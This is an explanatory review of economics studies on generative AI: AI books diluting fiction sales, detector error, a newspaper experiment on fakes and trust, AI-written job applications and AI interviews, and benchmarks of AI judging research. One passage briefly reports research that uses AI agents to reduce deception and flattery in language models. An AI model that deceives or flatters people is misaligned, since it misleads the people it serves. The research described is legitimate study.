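*Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines the effect on other authors directly. It tracks the daily sales, until the end of June 2026, of 14,419 self-published romance, fantasy, crime and other genre-fiction ebooks released between January 2023 and March 2026. The sales data came from one of the five largest publishers. The sample excludes titles that never ranked among Amazon's 1.5 million best sellers, so it leaves out most books that nobody buys.

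They also ran the whole text of each book through Pangram, an AI-text detector. A book has "substantial AI text" if Pangram flags more than 25% of its passages.

| | Share of titles | Share of sales | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI text | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% |
| Light AI text (up to 25%) | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| Substantial AI text (over 25%) | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% |

These shares cover each book's launch window, which is any pre-orders plus the first 90 days on sale. Measured by quarter, books with substantial AI text rose from almost none of the sample's sales in early 2023 to about 20% in the second quarter of 2026. The most successful one earned $643,000 before Amazon's commission, from 80,431 sales in a year.

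Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that cheap books harm other authors through dilution, which happens when books enter a market faster than its sales, revenue and top positions grow. Suppose 100 books share $1,000, an average of $10 each. A hundred AI books then arrive, win $100 from new readers and take $100 from the existing books. The average across all 200 books falls to $5.50, mostly because the AI books average only $2 each. The harm to the original authors is the fall in their books' average earnings from $10 to $9.

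Their most striking figures don't isolate this harm. Between the first quarter of 2023 and the first quarter of 2026, the number of titles selling in a quarter grew 19.2-fold and revenue grew 8.9-fold, so revenue per selling title more than halved. But the sample starts with books released in January 2023 and adds new releases over time. If 100 books came out every quarter, each earning $10 in its first quarter and $2 in every later one, the 13th quarter would have 13 times as many selling titles as the first and 3.4 times as much revenue. Revenue per title would fall from $10 to about $2.60, although no author would be worse off than before.

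The launch-window comparison avoids this problem because it covers the same time on sale for every book. Launch revenue per selling title fell in six of eight genres between books from 2023 and books from 2025. Among books with no AI text, it fell in seven of eight, so low-earning AI books pulling down the average can't fully explain the decline.

Even so, the data are observational, as Chakrabarty and colleagues acknowledge, because nobody assigned AI books to some genres and kept them out of others. Other changes could lower the earnings of human-written books. If successful authors began to use a little AI, they would leave the group with no AI text, and that group's average earnings would fall even if no author lost readers. The timing is also a difficulty, since launch revenue rose in 2024, when AI books were already spreading.

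Chakrabarty and colleagues reply that a market-wide slump would have affected every genre. Revenue per human-written book rose 35% in the group that combines fantasy, supernatural and horror, which AI reached latest and least. That is suggestive, but it is one group out of eight, and a fashion for fantasy could also explain the rise. They also found that books with no AI text held about 88% of the sample's top 25 positions in the months and genres with the fewest AI books, compared with about 63% where AI books were most common. Some of that difference arises because a genre with more AI books has fewer other books to fill the list.

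Reimers and Waldfogel found no such decline, and usage of human-written books stayed roughly flat through 2025. The studies measure different things. Reimers and Waldfogel averaged the logarithm of usage across all kinds of books, which mostly reflects the typical title, whereas a few best sellers can greatly change average revenue. Losses concentrated among the top self-published novelists could therefore appear in one study but not the other.

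Subscriptions may make dilution worse. Readers who pay about $12 a month for Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's subscription service, can read any book in it at no further charge, so trying an unknown author takes only time. Human-written books' lead over AI books in share of sales was 8.5 percentage points smaller in genres with more books in the service. But genres differ in other ways, so Chakrabarty and colleagues don't treat the subscription as the proven cause.

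The size of the loss also matters in court. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a 2025 case about training AI on copyrighted books, the judge wrote that market dilution could decide whether such training is lawful, but found that the plaintiffs had not supplied evidence of it. Publishers have a stake in that question, and one of them supplied the sales data.

### Images and 3D models

Human work seems to have fared worse in image markets. Reimers and Waldfogel contrast their results with those of Goldberg and Lam (2025), who studied a large stock-image marketplace that admitted AI images. More sellers entered and variety grew, but the output of images made without AI fell sharply. Artists did not necessarily leave, because, as Reimers and Waldfogel point out in their January version, the study counts images and not artists. An artist who takes up AI tools therefore adds to the AI total and reduces the non-AI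 total. They also cite Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), who found that established creators of anime- and manga-style art produced less after text-to-image tools arrived.

Buyers can judge a stock image at a glance, so an AI picture can replace a photographer's as soon as it looks right. Many readers of novels, however, come back for a particular author. That would explain why established writers have so far published more since AI arrived while some artists have produced less, though nobody has tested this by comparing the two markets directly.

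CGTrader, a marketplace for 3D models used in games, animation and other work, has reported that AI accounts for about one in six uploads but only about $1 in every $90 of revenue. If the AI uploads sold as well as the rest, they would bring in about $15 of every $90. The comparison understates how well AI models sell if the revenue includes sales of models uploaded years ago, before AI models were available. The company also has an interest in reporting this result, because it depends on human designers who need to believe that their work still sells.

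Chakrabarty and colleagues expect music to follow the same course as fiction, because it also has low entry costs and its listeners also find new work through shared rankings. Their data cover only books.

### What a detector can miss

Most of these results depend on sorting works into AI and human, and sorting mistakes matter more when they involve popular books. Suppose 500 of 1,000 books contain AI text, and careful editing hides it in 50 of them. Those 50 have 100 readers each, as many as the average human-written book, while the other 450 have 10 each. If a detector misses the 50, AI's estimated share of readers will be 8% when the true figure is 16%, and readers' estimated gain, by the formula above, will be 4.5% instead of 10%. The estimated loss to human authors will also be too small.

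False alarms distort the figures in the opposite direction. In Reimers and Waldfogel's sample, human-written books averaged about 82 ratings and AI books about 6. At those averages, if 23 of 100 books contained AI text, they would have about 138 ratings in all. If the detector wrongly flagged 1% of the 77 human-written books, the total attributed to AI would rise by about 63, or nearly half.

Pangram appears to do much better than that. In its developers' evaluation, which Chakrabarty and colleagues cite, it wrongly flagged 0.04% of human texts and missed 0.14% of AI texts. It also detected almost no AI in books from 2020 to 2022, which independently suggests that false alarms are rare. There is no equally good test for misses, because nobody has a list of published books whose authors used AI and edited the output well.

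Detectors also can't identify AI use that leaves no trace in the prose. In an April 2025 survey that Reimers and Waldfogel cite, 45% of 1,229 authors said they used AI to assist with their work, yet the detector found AI text in only about a tenth of established authors' books. Some of the difference must be AI use for plotting, research and marketing. The detector may also have missed some AI text because Reimers and Waldfogel ran it on short previews, and an author can write the opening by hand and generate the rest.

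AI books' share of revenue also depends on the cutoff. It would have been 15.2% if Chakrabarty and colleagues had set the cutoff at 10% of the text, and 7.1% at 50%. At every cutoff they tried, though, AI books had a smaller share of revenue than of titles. The fall in average usage since 2022 doesn't depend on a detector.

### More good books or worse filters

The book data support part of the argument that more attempts produce more good work. Readers have more moderately popular books to choose from, and a few AI books became hits. But Aguiar and Waldfogel's argument about music relied on surprise hits, and the top 200 new books in each category have not improved. Fradkin suggests that AI may make good enough books easier to write but outstanding ones rarer, because it makes books more alike. Suppose, for example, that the quality scores of 1,000 human works follow a bell curve with an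 average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and those of 4,000 AI works follow one with an average of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.7. On average, the best AI work would score about 2.0, too low for the human top ten.

Chakrabarty and colleagues have some evidence on whether AI hits are new in any useful sense. They looked for phrases of five or more words that appear in Google's index of books, but in no more than five of them, and nowhere in a huge snapshot of the web. Such phrases covered 41.6% of the text of the best-selling AI books, 37.2% of best-selling self-published books without AI text, and 19.1% of novels that had won or been nominated for literary prizes. AI hits therefore borrow somewhat more of their wording from existing books than other self-published bestsellers do, but the gap between popular genre fiction and prize-winning fiction is larger. If the AI hits are close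 substitutes for books that readers already had, the gain in 2025 was nearer 3% than 7%.

The claim that cheap production ruins the filters has less support so far. If readers could no longer tell good books from bad, AI books should have drawn a share of usage closer to their share of titles. Instead, they made up more than half of the titles in 2025 but had about an eighth of the usage. Star ratings also still differ between AI books and other books.

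The growing number of AI books near the top is harder to interpret. By 2026, books with substantial AI text made up 31% of new arrivals in each genre's top 25 in Chakrabarty and colleagues' sample. Either these books have improved or readers have become worse at avoiding them, and none of the books disclosed whether it contained AI text. The star ratings of AI books have risen towards those of human-written ones, which points to improvement if the ratings are genuine. The data cover only about three years. In McAdams's model, readers were better off at first and the collapse came later, so a market that still sorted books well in 2025 doesn't rule out a later collapse.

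## Whether people turn to trusted names when fakes spread

Readers have little to judge a newspaper by except its name, whereas book buyers can look at star ratings. If the reputation argument is right, convincing fakes should push readers towards names they trust. The opposite is also plausible. *It's All Fake News* (Rasul, 2025) cites research from 2003 on people who grow sceptical of news outlets and turn to alternative channels. The most direct test so far is a field experiment at a German newspaper.

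### Two quizzes

For *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026) worked with *Süddeutsche Zeitung* (SZ), a respected Munich daily with about 285,000 online subscribers. Filipe Campante, an economist at Johns Hopkins University, suspected that trustworthiness would become "very valuable" if it became scarce, according to a Nieman Lab article excerpted in beSpacific's *Trusted news sites may benefit in an internet full of AI-generated fakes*.

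In late February and early March 2025, SZ invited people to take a short quiz through an email to subscribers and a pop-up window shown to 1% of visitors to its site. The 17,199 people who took part were randomly assigned to one of two quizzes. One group saw three pairs of pictures and had to say whether AI had made the left one, the right one, both or neither. The control group saw similar pairs, all real photographs, and had to name the countries where they were taken. Both groups spent about four minutes looking at news pictures, but only the first learned how hard it is to spot a fake.

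The AI group got 28% of its answers right, and the control group got 88% right. Guessing among the four options would give 25%. Only about 2% of the AI group got all three pairs right.

All participants then answered questions about misinformation and trust. For about 6,000 of them, the researchers could also track subscriptions and visits to SZ's pages over the following months.

### Less trust, fewer cancellations

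The AI quiz raised concern about misinformation by about 0.3 standard deviations, even though the average answer was already 5.6 on a scale from 0 to 6. It also lowered trust in every outlet in the survey, including SZ itself.

| Outlet | Trust in the control group (0 to 3) | Effect of the AI quiz | Effect as a share of trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| SZ | 2.91 | −0.019 | −0.7% |
| ARD and ZDF (public broadcasters) | 2.80 | −0.023 | −0.8% |
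| *Bild* (tabloid) | 0.82 | −0.049 | −6% |
| Instagram | 0.76 | −0.047 | −6% |
| TikTok | 0.26 | −0.020 | −8% |
| X | 0.25 | −0.031 | −12% |

These changes are small. Combined into one index, they come to about 0.05 standard deviations in the 2026 slides and 0.1 in the working paper, *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2025). Trust fell far more, relative to its starting level, for the sources that readers already distrusted than for SZ. But it fell by about the same amount for all six sources relative to how much people's answers vary, so the table is only weak evidence that trusted names hold up better.

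But in the three days after the quiz, the AI group's daily visits to SZ rose by 2.5% relative to the control group's, from a base of about 4.7 a day. The extra visits went to political and economic news rather than sport. From the sixth day on, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

The effect on subscriptions took longer to appear. The groups did not clearly differ after two months, but after five months the share of people who still subscribed was about 1.1 percentage points higher in the AI group. Only 3% to 4% of people cancelled in that time, so the difference amounts to about a third fewer cancellations.

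With about 3,100 people in each group, the gain in retention comes to fewer than 40 subscribers, and the margin of error runs from about 0.3 to 2.1 percentage points. Campante and colleagues value the gain at €456,000 a year. Forty subscribers could not bring in that much, so the figure must be a projection to SZ's whole subscriber base, including the many people who would never open such a quiz.

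A hard quiz on any subject might also make people more engaged. In the control group, though, people who found their quiz hard visited and cancelled about as often as those who found it easy. This is not strong evidence against the explanation, because who found the quiz hard was not random.

### How demand can rise while trust falls

In the model behind the experiment, readers want accurate information, but every source contains some error. They rely less on a source when its error has a larger variance, meaning that its reports tend to stray further from the truth. AI fakes add error to every source, including good newspapers, because editors can be fooled too. But a careful newspaper catches some of the fakes, so its error increases less than its rivals' does.

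Suppose a reader divides attention between a trusted newspaper and a social media feed in inverse proportion to their error variances. The newspaper's variance starts at 1 and the feed's at 4, and fakes add 4 to the variance of any source that does nothing about them.

| | Paper's error variance | Feed's error variance | Paper's share of attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fakes | 1 | 4 | 80% |
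| Paper catches no fakes | 5 | 8 | 62% |
| Paper keeps out three quarters of the added error | 2 | 8 | 80% |
| Paper keeps out nine tenths of the added error | 1.4 | 8 | 85% |

In the last row, the paper has become less accurate, so readers are right to trust it less. They also rely on it more, because the feed has become so much worse. The experiment found this pattern.

The second row shows a good paper losing readers when fakes add the same error to every source, since readers have less reason to pay for a source that is no longer reliable. In this example the paper gains only if it lets through less than a quarter of the added error, because its variance started at a quarter of the feed's. To keep a large lead, a paper has to be very good at catching fakes, not just better than the rest.

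In an extension of Campante and colleagues' model where outlets choose how much to spend on checking, the better ones spend more, and the spread of fakes generally leads outlets to spend more than before. In another extension, where outlets set their own prices, the trusted ones charge more and still sell more, while less trusted ones have to cut their prices. The trusted outlets' margins rise because the alternatives have got worse, whereas in the reputation models a seller's margin has to rise to keep the seller honest.

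### How far the result reaches

About 94% of the participants already subscribed to SZ, and roughly half were 60 or older. The experiment therefore tests whether fakes help a trusted paper keep its customers, and provides very little evidence on whether they help it win new ones. The registered plan (Campante 2025, *AI Misinformation and Trust in News*) was to compare subscribers with non-subscribers, but only 1,004 non-subscribers took part. If 2% of the non-subscribers in the control group had later subscribed, that would be about ten people, and a one-third increase would add three or four.

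Light readers, who visited SZ about once every three days, showed no measurable increase in visits after the AI quiz, while heavy readers, with more than 11 visits a day, made 2.3% more. The data can't show whether the quiz works only on heavy readers, because a 2.3% rise for a light reader is less than 0.01 visits a day, and the margin of error on that estimate is about 0.07 in either direction. The answer makes little difference to the newspaper's traffic, since nearly all the extra visits would come from heavy readers either way.

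The quiz had no effect on how much people said they would pay, and the average answer changed by less than half a percent. So the experiment supports the model's prediction about demand but not yet its prediction about prices.

The effect on attitudes may also wear off. In February 2026 the researchers surveyed a different sample of 1,683 people and found no effect on concern about misinformation or on trust in any outlet. The survey was precise enough to rule out an effect close to the original 0.3 standard deviations. But its respondents were even more loyal than the first group, and their average trust in SZ was 2.997 out of 3, which left almost no room for it to rise.

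A quiz also differs from a flood of fakes because it tells people in a few minutes, and from a source they like, that they can't trust their eyes. People who come across fakes in everyday life may get no such warning, and then have no reason to go to another source. Warnings can also make people more doubtful without improving their judgement. In *Echoes of Doubt*, an online experiment with 897 Canadian adults, videos about how people can use ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney made participants more likely to call news stories false, but no better at telling true ones from false ones.

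The same team has run a larger trial at SZ. Campante and colleagues (2025), in *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption*, planned to split about 150,000 subscribers into three equal groups. One group would get an article with a quiz on spotting deepfake videos, another a link to an ordinary article, and the third no email. The registry lists the trial as completed in October 2025, but neither the registry entry nor the July 2026 slides on the first experiment include results from this trial.

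Its size should help, but less than it seems. If only one subscriber in ten opens the article, a 1.1-point effect on readers becomes 0.11 points across the whole group. With about 4% of people cancelling, chance alone would produce differences that large between groups of 50,000.

### Where people say they check a doubtful story

For people who don't subscribe to a quality newspaper, the evidence comes mostly from surveys. In its 2025 annual survey of news habits in 48 markets, the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford asked people what they would do to check something online that they suspected was false. According to its *Overview and key findings of the 2025 Digital News Report* (2025), 38% would go to a news outlet they trust, 35% to an official source such as a government website, 33% to a search engine, 25% to a fact-checking site and 14% to social media. People could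 name more than one.

In the Reuters Institute's *How the public checks information it thinks might be wrong*, 38% of people named a trusted news outlet as a place they would check, more than named any other source. Including people who would look for news outlets through a search engine or social media raises the share to 43%. Without them, it is about half in Denmark, Finland and Sweden, and lower in France, Italy and Spain, where fewer people trust the news. People with little formal education were much less likely to name news outlets, and more likely to say they didn't know where to go.

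The names people gave fit the reputation argument better than the totals do. Germans mostly named ARD, ZDF and the upmarket newspapers. *Bild* was missing from the German top ten and MailOnline from the British one, although both have huge audiences. People evidently distinguish between what they read and what they would rely on. However, they were describing what they would do, and many probably check less often than they say.

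In the 2026 survey, people did not turn more to the news brands they trusted, even though concern about misinformation grew. The Reuters Institute's *Platforms overtake publishers to become the leading sources of news globally* (2026) reports that trust in news fell from 40% to 37%, the lowest since the series began in 2015, and that social media and video networks overtook both television and news organisations' own sites as the most widely used source of news. Trust in most individual news brands held up better than trust in news as a whole, roughly as the model predicts.

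The share of people who pay for online news was flat at 17% across 20 richer countries, so fear of fakes hasn't so far produced a boom in subscriptions. That doesn't refute the SZ result, because an effect that small wouldn't show up in these figures. Keeping an extra 1.1% of subscribers would raise a 17% share by about 0.2 points, and the institute warns against reading much into differences of two points or less in a single country.

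Chatbots could compete with trusted names as a source of news. The share of people who use them for news each week rose from 7% to 10% in a year, but only 20% trust their answers on news. Just under half of respondents said one reason they click through to a source is to check the answer.

### Whether new and small outlets gain

Capozza, Haaland and colleagues (2026) take a less cheerful view of the SZ experiment in *News Consumption in the Digital Age*, a review for the *Annual Review of Economics*. They see the fall in trust as a harm that AI images do to outlets that had no part in making them. Both readings can be right, since SZ lost a little trust and kept more subscribers. But the experiment only tracked visits to SZ, so nobody knows whether the other outlets in the table gained anything to offset the trust they lost.

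A new outlet is badly placed to benefit from the spread of fakes, because readers don't know how well it catches them. Suppose a newcomer in the earlier example is as careful as the trusted paper, letting through only a tenth of the added error. If readers think it is equally likely to be this careful or to catch nothing, they will expect its error variance to be 3.2 instead of 1.4. Its share of attention against the feed then falls from 80% to 71%, while the established paper's rises to 85%.

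No experiment has tested whether people turn to a small or unknown outlet when fakes spread. In surveys, people mostly name established outlets, such as public broadcasters and upmarket newspapers, as places to check a story. Germany is a partial exception. People there also name many local and regional titles, though less often than the national ones, so a small outlet can be a trusted name if its readers have known it for years.

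Telling readers which sources are reliable might help newcomers more. In their review, Capozza and colleagues describe a Facebook experiment by Braghieri, Levy and Trachtman in which users followed pages that were less reliable than the ones they said they wanted, partly because they misjudged how reliable the pages were. Giving them information about reliability improved their choices. But the review also cites Aslett and colleagues, who found that credibility labels had little average effect on what people read.

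In work by Chopra, Haaland and Roth that the review covers, readers appeared to value news that confirms their beliefs about as much as accurate news. If so, people who are unsure about a story may turn to a source that agrees with them. In the 2025 Reuters Institute survey, left-leaning Americans said they would check a story with CNN, and right-leaning ones with Fox News. Campante and colleagues say they will study partisanship next.

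The best evidence on willingness to pay comes from a study of paywalls, not fakes. Martin, Vasserman and Pfiffer used the partly random timing of when readers hit a paywall to work out which articles make them subscribe. According to Capozza and colleagues, readers were very willing to pay for reporting on subjects such as local politics and public health, and click counts badly understated the demand for investigative journalism. That is good news for a small outlet that does original local reporting, provided readers reach it.

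## Whether AI can tell good work from bad when producers also use AI

Newspaper readers can rely on a name they know, but an employer hiring a stranger online often has little to judge by except a short written application. AI can now write a good one for anybody. Economists have therefore used hiring to measure how much employers lose when applications stop being informative, and to test whether AI can give them better information about applicants.

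### What a tailored application used to reveal

On Freelancer.com, a large site for one-off jobs, workers send employers a short proposal and a bid, the price they want. An employer may receive about 60 of these within minutes, according to Tuck's *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) used a language model to score how closely each proposal for a coding job fitted the job post, and click data to measure how long the worker spent on it. Before language models spread, a score one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the bid by $26, in a market where bids ran from $30 to $250. The better-fitting proposals came from workers who had put in more effort, and those workers were more likely to complete the job, so employers were right to pay more for them.

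After workers gained access to language models, the amount employers would pay for a tailored proposal fell sharply, and a proposal's score for tailoring no longer predicted whether the worker would finish the job. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, those with higher scores tended to have taken less effort.

AI may also have changed the jobs on offer and the workers' productivity, so comparing the market before and after can't isolate the effect of losing the signal. Galdin and Silbert therefore fitted a version of Spence's signalling model to the earlier data, then simulated the same market without written proposals, so that employers see only bids and workers' profiles.

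| Outcome | Change when proposals carry no information |
|---|---|
| Hires from the ablest fifth of workers | −19% |
| Hires from the weakest fifth | +14% |
| Average wage | −5% |
| Jobs filled | −1.5% |
| Workers' surplus | −4% |
| Employers' surplus | less than +1% |
| Total surplus | −1% |

The most able workers lose so much because employers have almost nothing else to judge them by. Proposals had a correlation of 0.55 with estimated ability, so they accounted for about 30% of the variation in it. Workers' visible characteristics, including their reputation on the site, accounted for about 3%. More able workers also tend to have higher costs, which hurts them when employers choose on price alone. Employers end up with weaker workers but pay them less, so their profits hardly change.

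In the simulation, the signal disappears completely and employers have no time to find another. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied how employers responded when Freelancer.com introduced its AI writing tool in April 2023. They had 5 million cover letters for more than 100,000 jobs and could see which workers used the tool, though employers could not. Workers used it for only 17% of letters, but the correlation between how well a letter fitted the job and whether the employer contacted the worker fell by 51%, and the correlation with job offers fell by 79%. OpenAI had released GPT-4 a month earlier, so other AI tools may account for part of the fall.

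The tool helped weak writers most, improving the best writers' letters 27% less than the worst writers'. Employers relied a little more on workers' past reviews, whose correlation with callbacks rose by 5%. This gain is small compared with the loss, and it favours people who already have reviews. Cui and colleagues found no change in the number of hires or completed jobs, which fits the small effect on employers in the simulation.

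Most workers sent the AI's draft with little or no editing. When the same worker spent one standard deviation longer editing a draft, the chance of an offer was 0.31 percentage points higher, about half the average offer rate for AI-assisted letters. Workers may edit more when they want a job more or suit it better, so the editing itself may not have caused the difference.

In two field experiments, *Labor market signals* (2026) found that language models improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but brought no more interview invitations, because the gains were mostly in standardised passages that had little influence on recruiters. Recruiters who learned that applicants were using language models placed more value on good letters written by people, but they can act on that preference only if they can tell which letters people wrote.

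### When AI makes a signal sharper

AI doesn't have to blur the difference between good and bad applicants. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, a paper by Bo Cowgill, Natalia Berg-Wright and Pablo Hernandez Lagos, presents a model in which the effect depends on whether people who are good at the job without AI gain more from using it than people who are not. Cowgill, an economist at Columbia Business School, explained the model to Benzell and Fradkin in a podcast episode named after the paper.

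Suppose a strong applicant's letter scores 8 out of 10 and a weak one's scores 5. If AI raises both to 9, the employer can't tell the applicants apart by their letters. Now suppose the employer assigns a data analysis with no maximum score, and AI raises the strong applicant's score from 8 to 16 and the weak one's from 5 to 7. The gap grows from 3 points to 9, so the employer should ask everyone to use AI.

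Cowgill suspects that weak applicants often gain more from AI because too many people already score near the maximum on the usual tests. His own experiment fits that pattern. According to Cui and colleagues' summary, AI assistance made employers less accurate at screening applicants and investors less accurate at screening startup pitches. However, Cowgill's participants knew who had used AI, which employers usually don't know.

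Employers may do better to change how they test applicants than to try to detect AI. Galdin suggests live tests for the more valuable jobs, or hiring a person for the first 10% of the work before offering the rest. Both cost the employer more than reading a cover letter.

### Interviews conducted by AI

AI has made one kind of live test, the job interview, much cheaper. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) ran an experiment with a recruitment firm filling entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. They randomly assigned applicants who passed an initial screening to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The agent told applicants at the start that it was an AI, and it followed the same guide as the recruiters. Applicants then took a language and reasoning test, and a human recruiter always decided whether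 to make an offer.

*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment systems, describes an experiment with about 67,000 eligible applicants. The main comparison covers the 53,660 whom the researchers assigned directly to a human or an AI interviewer. Recruiters made offers to 8.70% of applicants interviewed by people and 9.73% of those interviewed by the AI, an increase of 12%. The share of all applicants who started the job was 18% higher with the AI interviewer, and the share who stayed at least a month was 17% higher.

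If recruiters had simply become more generous, the extra hires should have been worse, and retention should have risen by less than offers did. It rose by more. Jabarian and Henkel's 2026 revision of *Voice AI in Firms* adds that the workers hired after AI interviews were no less productive. Most of the firm's recruiters had expected otherwise. About 60% of them predicted that AI interviews would be of lower quality, and about half predicted worse retention, according to Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*

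Transcripts suggest that the AI's advantage was consistency. It covered more of the required topics on average, and its interviews contained more of the features that predicted an offer in interviews conducted by people. Recruiters gave fewer low scores and more middling ones after AI interviews, but no more high ones. The AI therefore seems to have helped acceptable applicants who might otherwise have had poor interviews, without finding more outstanding ones.

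The method also has drawbacks. About 5% of applicants ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to an AI, and the agent had technical problems in 7% of cases. Recruiters needed about twice as long to review an AI interview as one of their own, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*. Of the applicants who had a choice, 78% picked the AI, and they had lower test scores than those who picked a person, so a firm that offers the choice can't judge the interviewers by comparing the two groups' results. The evidence comes from one firm and one kind of job. The paper discloses that Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory post at the firm after the study was finished.

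### Who bears the cost of a better test

*Better Together* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) studied AI interviews for junior technical jobs at micro1, a recruitment platform that employs two of the paper's authors. In the first experiment, 1,108 applicants completed a 30 to 40 minute AI interview. For each candidate, the researchers randomly decided whether the recruiter saw the AI's report or only the CV and an automated score for it. Hiring managers then interviewed everyone on the shortlists without knowing which group each candidate came from. They passed 46% of the candidates recruiters chose with the report and 29% of those chosen without it. The margin of error on the difference is wide, from about 1 to 34 percentage points.

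In the second experiment, 34,493 people applied for one programming job, and the platform asked a random half to take the AI interview first. Finalists from that group passed 20 percentage points more often, but the margin of error for that difference includes zero.

The report helped partly by exposing false claims. About 21% of candidates who finished the interview had listed a required skill on their CV but showed no proficiency in it, according to the AI. An independent expert who watched 60 of the recordings agreed with 96.1% of the AI's judgments on whether a candidate had shown any proficiency. In past data from the platform, adding the report also improved predictions of who would pass the final interview much more for junior candidates, whose CVs contain less information, than for experienced ones.

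Three quarters of the people invited to the AI interview did not finish it. The interview works like the entry fees economists have proposed for crowded markets, except that applicants spend time instead of money, and nobody receives what they spend. In the first experiment, the 1,108 people who finished spent between 550 and 740 hours on the interview in total, while running it costs the firm very little.

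Requiring applicants to spend time on an interview is useful if it mostly deters people who don't much want the job. Aka and colleagues think it did, because people who completed the interview were more likely than those who dropped out to report a new job on LinkedIn five months later, even if they had failed it. But people with several offers have less reason to spend 40 minutes on an AI interview. Aka and colleagues also cite an experiment by Avery and colleagues with roughly 3,000 applicants for American technology jobs, in which requiring a recorded interview that an AI would evaluate cut the number who continued by about 53% and deterred women and the best-qualified applicants most.

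### Judging research proposals

Two competent examiners will usually agree on whether a programmer can use a given tool, but it is much harder to settle whether a research proposal is worth a year's work. *TASTE*, a benchmark that Baig, Joren and Benton published in August 2026, tests whether AI models can judge proposals for AI safety research the way experienced researchers do.

Baig and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals and recruited ten researchers to score them from 1 to 5, with four researchers scoring each proposal. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussions, researchers' preferences between two proposals matched their colleagues' 53% of the time, barely better than chance. After the discussions, the figure was 68%, counting only judgements about which a researcher felt strongly confident.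 Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which a strongly confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. They estimate that other experts agree with these preferences 77% of the time.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the experts on 60% of the pairs when it reasoned at length and on 48% when it reasoned briefly. The other models did no better than chance, and the lowest scored about 41%. Baig and colleagues wrote in their announcement of *TASTE* that future models could close the gap.

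Agreement with experts understates a judge's accuracy when the experts also make mistakes. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, and that the experts are equally accurate and err independently. Agreement of 77% between experts then implies that each picks the better proposal about 87% of the time. The best model's 60% agreement implies that it picks the better one about 64% of the time, which is better than chance but well below the experts.

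Commenters on the *TASTE* announcement objected that the researchers, unlike the models, could discuss the proposals. One of the benchmark's authors agreed that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked. Another commenter calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal. The more basic limitation is that nobody carried out the proposed research, so the benchmark measures whether a model shares experts' opinions, and experts can be wrong about which projects will succeed.

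*IdeaTaste* (2026), another test of AI review, gave six models the scientific literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their research proposals with papers from 2026. In a blind review of a selection, experts rated the AI proposals below the published work, with the smallest gap in presentation and the largest in expected success. A reviewer who judges by presentation will therefore overrate AI proposals, just as employers could no longer rely on the polish of a letter.

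Even expert reviewers may find the differences small. In *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* (2026), they compared proposals from a fairly small model trained for the task with proposals drawn from published papers. Each kind won 25 comparisons and 10 were ties, and the reviewers were rarely unanimous.

Models also do poorly at reviewing finished papers. *The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)* (2026) tested ten models on 300 papers from six disciplines. Structured access to tools raised the scores of four models from roughly 20–33 to 47–52, which moved them only from grade E to grade D.

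### Why checking is easier than judging

Results are quite different when an experiment or a computer can settle the matter. Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked AI agents to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in language models, such as deception and flattery, that public benchmarks can measure. The agents' best methods reduced them significantly. These methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not trained for and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, cite analyses of "experimental research taste" according to which AI already directs its own research better than human experts, after this ability doubled every three months for a year.

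The same divide can exist within a single piece of work. Hall and Myers compared the newest AI models' work with a leading political scientist's published papers. The models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions. A reviewer can test a design against known rules, such as whether a comparison rules out other explanations, but has no such rules for judging whether a question is worth asking.

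Part of the reason is that repeated attempts help more when the test is reliable. Suppose one attempt in twenty at a problem succeeds. With a test that never errs, 60 attempts give a 95% chance of finding a solution, and the failures use only computing time. The judge from the earlier example about rare good items passes 90% of good work and 10% of bad. With that judge, only about a third of what passes is good, and making more attempts doesn't raise that share.

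Developers can also use tests to train models. A computer can check millions of times a day whether a program runs, whereas ten researchers needed long sessions of scoring and discussion to produce 92 usable comparisons. The *TASTE* author who replied to commenters expects models to get much better at research whose results can be measured, but is unsure how far that skill will carry over to work that can't be measured.

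How well an AI filter can protect buyers therefore depends on the kind of claim. A filter can confirm that a quotation appears in its source, for example, but the evidence so far gives less reason to trust it to judge whether a novel is worth eight hours or whether a news story matters. Many products need both kinds of assessment. A travel guide contains facts that a computer can look up, along with recommendations that require judgement.

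### What sways an AI judge

The order in which AI judges see work can also affect their judgments. When Baig and colleagues swapped the order of two proposals, a model's stated probability of preferring one of them moved by up to 25 percentage points. A shift that large could lower a proposal's chance of being judged better from 60% to 35%, reversing the model's choice. They averaged the results from both orders, but the models with the biggest swings still agreed less with the experts. An AI assistant that reads search results only once, in the order a website supplies, can't average across orders to reduce this effect.

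Models also gave proposals too much credit for answering the assigned question, despite instructions not to focus on that. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Its overall score of 60% implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs that answered the same question, below the 50% expected by chance. When the researchers removed the question, models' accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 percentage points, or about three pairs. The sample is tiny, but the error is plausible for systems trained to follow instructions.

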